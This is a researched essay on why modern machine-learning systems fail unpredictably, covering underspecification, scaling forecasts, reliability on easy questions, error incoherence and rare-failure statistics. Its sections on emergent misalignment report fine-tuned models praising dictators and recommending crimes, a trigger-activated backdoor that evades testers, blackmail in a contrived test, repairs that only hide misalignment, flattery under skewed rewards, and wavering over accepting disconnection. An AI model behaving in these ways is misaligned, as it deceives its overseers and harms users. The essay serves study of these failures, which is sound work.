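*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program trained to diagnose skin cancer from photographs. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, and the program learned to rely heavily on the ink. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means getting the right answers by using a feature that accompanies those answers in the training data but not everywhere else.

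The ink was a useful clue because it reflected a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that a photograph does not show. A program that used the ink would therefore score higher on held-out photographs than one that ignored it. In a clinic, however, the program would have to help doctors make that judgement, before anyone had drawn on the skin.

When a wrong rule fits the training data best, every program that learns well from the data should develop the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained programs often develop different faults.

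### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out examples. They gave the first full account of what underspecification means for machine-learning systems in use, although statisticians already knew that one set of data can have many near-best models.

Two models of an epidemic can fit the early data equally well and still predict very different peaks. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate the growth rate, but not β and D separately. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, the rate is also 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a day. At the peak, however, the first model has 30% of the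 population infected at once and the second less than 5%. Which pair of values a training program returns can depend on the value of D at which its search starts.

A neural network also starts training with partly random parameter values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in the random seed used to set these values. They also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and gave each its final training from a different random starting point. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on damaged versions of them. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

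| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The ResNet copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on pixelated ones. Still, most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies. Testing any one of them on pixelated images would have shown accuracy falling from 76% to around 20%, with a difference of only a few points between seeds.

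The medical example is a program that checks retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. Researchers made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of their final training. The copies' ability to tell diseased eyes from healthy ones varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training than on 3,712 standard test images, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Two copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could receive either copy, and the standard test would not show which it had.

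Simple models can have the same problem. The team built 1,000 formulas that predict pressure inside the eye from genes, using data from mostly British people. The formulas were about equally accurate for other British people, but their accuracy for that group was only weakly correlated (0.135) with their accuracy for people from other backgrounds.

Language models vary in this way too. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed about equally well with human judgements (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But they differed in how closely their links between professions and gender followed US employment statistics, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

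BERT had 340 million parameters, and some models now have more than a thousand times as many. The best evidence on whether random choices still matter at that size comes from research into how training a model on one subject changes its behaviour on others.

### Narrow training, broad changes

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for the end of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer is roughly one that shows malice towards people or promotes harmful or illegal acts.

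*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers after training on flawed code, in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the better estimate of how widely the behaviour had spread, because the team picked the eight questions after seeing that they gave interesting results. Most of the misalignment disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course.

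The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that this model behaved normally without the trigger but was strongly misaligned when it was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have passed the model.

Before publishing, the team described various possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", according to The Decoder. When people on social media later called the finding obvious, Owain Evans, a member of the team, replied that researchers who did not know the results had failed to expect them, according to *on emergent misalignment*.

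Other teams soon produced the effect with different training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused broad misalignment. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and subtle errors are also more likely to slip into real training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts.

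But the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds, and compared the results with a copy trained on secure code. Two models became clearly more misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the other seven with neither. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, average alignment fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other, and only the second fall was statistically significant. This suggests that random choices still matter in large pretrained models, but two seeds are too few to show how much. Nor does a significant result in one run and a non-significant result in the other prove that the two runs differed.

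In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight newer open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They scored each change from 0 (no worse than before) to 1 (as bad as possible). The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tasks, and Qwen may have scored low because the fine-tuning method changed less of its unusual architecture. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently only in models above 200 billion parameters, but Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with size, and their most affected model had only 14 billion.

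Domingues and colleagues also put Betley's eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. Among 1,317 pairs with identical rates of misaligned answers, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Models trained on insecure code averaged a zero rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions, even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Asking more questions of the same sort helped only a little, reducing the unexplained variation in behaviour from 40.5% with eight questions to 35.8% with 56.

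### Competing explanations

One explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from the text they read, and that training on bad examples in a narrow area strengthens an unpleasant one. To look for such a character, Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into about two million features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

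On this account, the model treats bad answers as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating, which would explain why training on flawed code for a security course did little harm. Nadaf's results fit this explanation less well. When he fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on both kinds of code, it gave at least as many misaligned answers after training on the course code (4.5% to 8.0%) as after training on the other kind (1.8% to 5.2%).

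Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that fine-tuning makes a model switch to an evil character. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. A model merely instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. They also found that the same training content caused about half as much misalignment when presented as code instead of advice.

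The correlation probably overstates the method's accuracy. Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of the network that gave the best fit, so forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. Much of the surprise in 2025 was therefore epistemic, because the information was already in the model and people lacked a predictor that used it.

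Schreiber and Goldstein instead attribute the misalignment to training for too long, because models in their runs learned most of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. This doesn't explain why extra training would make a model malicious, and it could be true alongside either of the other accounts. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because each explanation is based on a different combination of models, data and training methods.

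### What past behaviour can rule out

All this evidence comes from particular models. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer could conclude from behaviour alone, even with unlimited observations. They make three assumptions that favour the observer:

- The AI acts as if it had a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what.
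- The AI is grounded, so its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where people observed it.
- The AI always chooses the decision that its world model rates best by a known measure of success.

Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable under changed conditions if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be inferior under every world model that fits the earlier observations. They call the AI strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decisions.

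The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can observe a patient's type, only their blood pressure and whether they recover.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A? | Recovers with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | No | Yes |
| 2 | Abnormal | No | Yes |
| 3 | Abnormal | Yes | No |
| 4 | Normal | Yes | Yes |
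| 5 | Abnormal | No | No |

Treatment A cures two types in five and treatment B cures three, so the AI prescribes B. If every patient also takes a drug that normalizes blood pressure, which treatment will the AI choose?

Types 1 and 4 had normal blood pressure already, so nothing changes for them. B cures both and A cures only type 4, so B has an advantage of one type in five, or 0.2. Types 2, 3 and 5 make up the other 0.6 of patients, and no one has seen them with normal blood pressure. The AI might believe that with the new drug B would cure all three and A none, which would give B a total advantage of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. It might equally believe that A would cure all three and B none, which would give B an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

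More overlap between the old and new conditions would help. Let q be the share of patients whose blood pressure was normal already, and a the advantage of B among them. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the observer can be sure that the AI will choose B when

q × a − (1 − q) > 0

In the example, q is 0.4 and a is 0.5, so the left side is −0.4. If a stayed at 0.5, the observer could rule out treatment A if more than two-thirds of patients already had normal blood pressure.

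Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out none of the AI's possible choices if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what. The range also widens if the AI's beliefs are only roughly correct or if its goal differs slightly from the known measure of success. If nothing connects its goal with that measure, the observer learns nothing about its choice.

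Despite these limits on certainty, an observer who can't rule out a decision may still have good reason to think it unlikely, because training produces some compatible models more often than others. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 could in principle have scored almost anything on pixelated images, but most scored within a few points of 20%. Someone who has trained many similar systems can predict how the next one will behave fairly well, though without a guarantee, if the new conditions resemble ones in which those systems have already run.

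### Changing the training

Training on more varied data reduces the number of rules that fit the data. BiT's larger training set probably partly explains why it recognised 56% of pixelated images while ResNet-50 recognised 20%, although BiT was also a bigger network. But copies of BiT still varied much more on damaged photographs than on ordinary ones, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies.

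In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied fine-tuning in which Google's Gemini learns from answers written by another model, its teacher. Filtering out answers that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait from Gemini. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed two faults, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, whereas deleting those prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the remaining data carry such traits.

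Developers can also correct a model after training or stop its training sooner. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, they found a copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. Both remedies depend on a test that detects the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some fixes only hid the misalignment, so that models passed the standard questions but misbehaved in a particular context.

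### Stress tests and unfamiliar inputs

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which look for specific weaknesses that don't show up in an average score. A tester can compare results between groups, such as patients with different skin types, or use data from a new source, such as another camera. A tester can also change a detail of the input that shouldn't affect the output, then check whether the output changes.

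Stress tests reveal differences that standard tests miss, but each covers only the kind of change it simulates. Among the ResNet copies, how well a copy did on one kind of damaged photograph was at best weakly related to how well it did on another. A developer who chose the copy that did best on pixelated images would have had little reason to expect it to do well on blurred ones.

Since nobody can test every change in advance, a system could flag inputs that look unfamiliar and pass them to a person. One method is to run several separately trained models and check whether they disagree. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs of ResNet copies disagreed about 51% of the images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Pairs of BiT copies disagreed about 25% of the ObjectNet images and 9% of the ordinary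 ones. Disagreement is therefore a warning sign, but an operator who sent every disputed case to a person would also send many ordinary ones.

The method fails when all the models share a fault. Ten skin-cancer programs that had all learned to look for ink could agree on a wrong answer. An input can also look familiar when the situation is new. In Bellot and colleagues' example, a patient on the blood-pressure drug has a normal reading, like many earlier patients, so an alarm that checked only the reading would not go off. Similarly, if Li and colleagues are right that emergent misalignment is worst on prompts close to the fine-tuning data, an alarm for prompts far from those data would miss the worst answers.

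### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's activations could reveal information that its behaviour does not. Wang and colleagues could distinguish their misaligned models from the others using the toxic-persona feature, which sometimes indicated misalignment before their test questions did. They propose using it as an early warning.

Repairs based on activations have had mixed results. Nadaf blocked a small set of internal patterns throughout fine-tuning and cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model then failed to learn what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a partial repair of Llama-3.3-70B, which gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Two ways of pushing its activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%.

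The internal direction associated with misalignment in one model may also be the wrong one to remove from another. Li and colleagues found this direction in a model trained on insecure code, then removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, and the copy became more misaligned. Removing the direction found in the medical model itself did reduce misalignment, so a developer who relies on this repair would need to find the direction again after each new round of training.

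## Whether more capable models fail more predictably

AI companies regularly replace their models with more capable ones, which usually make fewer errors. The remaining errors could be easier or harder to predict. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found evidence for both. A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers make it larger, but particular abilities can appear abruptly.

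Average error here means the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gave a probability of p to the word that actually came next, the loss for that word is −ln p. This is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The average loss over many texts follows a regular pattern called a scaling law:

L(N) ∝ N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters and α is a positive constant. If α were 0.1, doubling the model's size would reduce the loss by about 7%. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data and computing power, provided developers increase all three together. A company can therefore estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

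Individual skills improve less predictably with scale than overall performance does. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Someone extrapolating from the small models would have expected the largest one to fail at addition too. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. They warn that harmful abilities could also appear unexpectedly.

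### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities like these as emergent, because models below a certain size did no better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score answers can create the jump.

Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get about 1% of answers right (0.8²⁰). At 90% per step it will get 12% right, and at 99% it will get 82%. As the model improves steadily at single steps, its score for whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. If each correct step earned credit, the score would rise without a jump.

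This explains how gradual progress can produce a jump, but people who ask for a sum need the whole answer to be right. The jump can also remain hard to forecast. If a forecaster predicts 95% accuracy per step and the true figure is 97%, the model will get 54% of answers right instead of the expected 36%. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that changing the scoring does not remove every jump.

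### Forecasting a particular skill

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks on which earlier researchers had tested models of increasing size. Scores improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, as the models' loss improved, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Experimental details could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's models followed a clean trend while another's did not, although both teams had trained models on some of the same text. Their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues allowed that better methods might overcome these difficulties.

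Later results suggest that better methods do improve forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Accuracy on 12 popular benchmarks followed a simple law as long as the amount of training text per parameter stayed the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho then worked with two colleagues on a more flexible forecaster, described in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). It is a neural network that learns from the past scores of open models instead of fitting one fixed curve to every task. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on kinds of model it had not been trained on. Some of the uncertainty in the earlier forecasts was therefore epistemic,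 since a better predictor removed it.

These forecasts work best when little changes besides scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of text have similar abilities when their loss is the same, though the link between loss and a given ability can still be irregular. Companies also train their models further before release. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that this later training produces large differences between models that used similar amounts of computing power. A forecast that is accurate for a newly trained model may therefore not hold for the released version.

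Even a perfect forecast of this kind gives only an average, so a hospital using the model would still not know which answers to check.

### Errors on easy questions

If models failed only on questions that people find hard, users could work out what to check. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested whether this is the case by comparing 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, built by an open scientific project. The newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

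The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled words, named the largest city near a given place, answered science questions and edited texts. The team worded each question in 15 natural ways and rated its difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail. For example, adding 24,427 and 7,120 had a difficulty of about 35.

Models generally got more answers wrong as difficulty rose, so human expectations had some value as forecasts. But models still made some errors at almost every level of difficulty, however low. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

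Larger models and those with more training in following instructions also left fewer questions unanswered. Suppose an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and leaves 50 unanswered, while a later model answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. The later model gives twice as many correct answers but also twice as many wrong ones, so an answer from either model has a 60% chance of being right.

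Much of what the study counts as avoidance by the early models was text that didn't answer the question, such as an irrelevant continuation of it, so it isn't a sign of caution. Still, users can easily notice and discard irrelevant text, whereas they may miss a plausible wrong answer.

To see whether people would catch such errors, the team asked participants to judge the models' answers. Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. Only easy additions and a wider range of word puzzles, both simple to check, came close to being safe. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

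Zhou and colleagues do not think these faults are inevitable. Developers had rewarded high scores and answers that looked helpful, and training had often penalised expressions of doubt. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, which have since become standard.

### How later models compare

After the study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the faults still occurred, but not how often.

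Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, measured errors on easy questions more carefully. They corrected or removed faulty questions in 15 older benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered. On most of these benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. But on most of the corrected benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 answered every question correctly. In one question, someone stirred coffee with a pen and found that "it got full of ink", and the model had to choose whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Most of the models tested, including o3-mini, chose incorrectly.

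Some of the errors followed a pattern. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event over 85% of the time. A user who knew about this fault could avoid it, but nobody had reported it before, and a high average score would not have revealed it.

Newer models' accuracy also holds up better when a request is reworded, though it still drops. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success across ten variants of a request. For one type of instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83% to 40%. If every variant had an independent chance of success equal to the ordinary accuracy, the stricter scores would have been only about 66% and 16%. The failures therefore seem to cluster on particular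 requests, so a forecaster could learn which requests are likely to fail.

It isn't clear that size alone makes models more consistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger ones answered paraphrased questions more consistently. Letting a model reason before answering also helped, though answers still often changed. But *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found no dependable link between size and sensitivity to wording among ten open models. The correlation ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks, and with only ten models, such values could easily arise by chance. The Qwen3 comparison is probably the better test of size because its models come from one family.

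Models have improved more slowly at declining to answer. *TrustDABench* (2026) gave models data-analysis questions that could not be answered from the data. The best-performing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, failed to give a valid refusal about two-thirds of the time.

Similarly capable models can also differ greatly in how readily they guess. In *Relay-Bench* (2026), a set of difficult chained problems, Claude Opus 4.7 was much more likely than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro to withhold an answer, although the test gave no credit for doing so. The sample was small, at 90 responses, but it suggests that willingness to guess depends on how a company trains its models as well as on how capable they are.

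Overall, more capable models make fewer errors, but those errors are not reliably easier to predict. In the Princeton tests, agents' reliability improved only slightly. In the assessor study with 18 rating scales, OpenAI's o1 was more accurate than GPT-4o, but forecasters were worse at predicting which questions o1 would get wrong.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how the balance between these two kinds of error changes as models improve and tasks get harder. They wanted to know whether a very capable AI that failed would steadily pursue a wrong goal or be a "hot mess" whose actions served no goal.

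They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely single answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Four numbers can represent an answer to a question with four options, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If A is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and those of the correct answer.

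- A model that always chooses B answers (0, 1, 0, 0), so its error is 1 + 1 = 2. Its average answer is the same, which means that bias² is 2 and the variance is 0. Its error-incoherence is 0.
- A model that chooses B, C and D equally often also has an error of 2. Its average answer is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so bias² is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3. The variance is the remaining 2/3, and the error-incoherence is 2/3 ÷ 2 = 1/3.

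A model that spreads its answers over the wrong options has an error-incoherence of only one third, because it still never chooses A. A model has to be right some of the time to score much higher. If it chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, its error is 2(1 − p) and its bias² is 2(1 − p)², so its error-incoherence is p. A model that is right nine times in ten therefore scores 0.9.

A model that always gives the same wrong answers to the same tenth of the questions is just as accurate but scores 0. Someone who has already tested it can predict which of those questions it will fail.

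### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to every question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tests included two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA for science and MMLU for general knowledge. In SWE-bench, models repaired real software, and the researchers recorded which of the software's tests each repair passed. The researchers also asked safety questions, including whether the models would accept being disconnected.

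For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples. The variance therefore includes the effects of changing the prompt, random sampling and any rounding differences. The main results for these benchmarks use a logarithmic measure of error instead of the squared one, but both measures showed the same trends.

Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length on all the main tests. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run when asked about being disconnected.

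Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. To check this, Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence.

That comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than from a weakness in the models. By contrast, deliberately giving models more room to reason improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

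Averaging o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions in groups of up to 32 helped more. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance were both 0.5 for single answers, averaging four answers would reduce the variance to 0.125 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. This works for questions but seldom for an agent's actions, because actions such as deleting a database often can't be undone.

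### The mixed effect of size

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU, using the length of the largest model's reasoning to estimate each question's difficulty. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed flat or rose as models grew, with considerable noise. The pattern was similar on GPQA and in Google's Gemma 3 models, but Meta's Llama 3 did not follow it on MMLU.

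Part of the rise in error-incoherence on hard questions may reflect progress. A small model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. If a larger model gets the question right 40% of the time and otherwise gives that same wrong answer, its error-incoherence is 0.4, even though it is more accurate.

Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow a long series of steps reliably. The experiment is well controlled, but the networks are very different from chatbots or software agents.

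Other research has had mixed results. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared models' next-word probabilities with those of a stronger model. Variance's share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% to 49% as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. But this variance is across the possible next words at one point in an answer, not across repeated answers, so the finding supports the hot-mess result only indirectly.

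*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that different models often gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Their errors were concentrated in questions that required calculating probabilities or involved changing scientific knowledge. This agreement shows that failures on hard questions can follow a pattern that people can learn, although it doesn't show that a single model gives the same answer each time it is run.

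### Is "incoherence" the right word?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, argues that the word "incoherence" is misleading. In everyday speech, an incoherent agent can't carry out a plan. By the paper's definition, however, a broken program that always gives the same output is perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever fail. According to the critique, there is little reason to feel reassured that such a model would not pursue harmful goals.

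In a reply on the same page, Hägele and colleagues agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. They also accepted that they had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence. They then revised their blog post to use "error incoherence" and to explain that the term describes what errors look like, not how often they occur.

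The critique also disputes the claims about size, pointing out that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions and slightly more incoherent errors only in the hardest group. The revised post fairly describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", but the paper's abstract still emphasises the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues stand by the link between longer reasoning and incoherence, which they call their most robust finding.

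The most important disagreement is about what these results imply for future AI. The revised post calls them "a piece of evidence" that failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The critique replies that no result from these experiments could have supported a conclusion about superintelligence.

The choice of tasks is a good reason for caution. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with clear correct answers to measure bias, and they believe the models' training goals for these tasks were sound. The tests are therefore little guide to models whose training rewards the wrong thing. For instance, GPT-4o consistently flattered people when OpenAI's rewards favoured flattery. Hägele and colleagues expect bias from badly chosen goals to dominate in such cases as models become more capable, and they recommend more research on it. A model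 that behaved well in tests but pursued another aim elsewhere would also show little bias in the tests.

The critique is right that a low error rate usually matters more than whether the errors are random or consistent. A hospital should prefer a model that errs at random on one prescription in a million to one that errs consistently on one in a thousand, unless it can identify and avoid the consistent errors. But the type of error affects how the hospital can catch it. The hospital can expose inconsistent errors by asking the model the same question several times, but it needs an independent source of correct answers to find consistent ones.

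## Whether rare failures can be forecast before release

A failure that happens once in a million uses will probably not appear in any test before release, but a service used a billion times a day would fail this way about a thousand times a day. To forecast such failures, developers have to infer them from tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What a clean test record proves

If a system fails on a share p of its uses, independently each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system gets through 10,000 independent trials without failing, its failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 failures in a million uses.

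Medical researchers apply the rule of three to side effects that no patient in a trial had, which gives an upper limit on how often the effect occurs, not an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, using this limit to classify how common a side effect is can make it look more frequent than it is. The limit also depends on how well the trial detects harm, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to check whenever a trial reports no events. If testers notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

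In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Other aims require even more driving, as the table shows.

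| Aim (at 95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is lower, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

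Safer self-driving cars are harder to assess because they produce fewer failures to count. A developer can learn a lot about crashes from test drives, but it can't learn much about deaths until its cars are in wide use.

RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from an exact formula, so it isn't affected by the objection in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that RAND's model and similar ones use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock did use the bell curve for the figures in the billions, but they consider it suitable above 30 deaths, and those figures assume nearly 100. The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, which is a more serious problem, because a developer that changes its driving software every few weeks may never drive 275 million miles with one version.

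### Extrapolating from near misses

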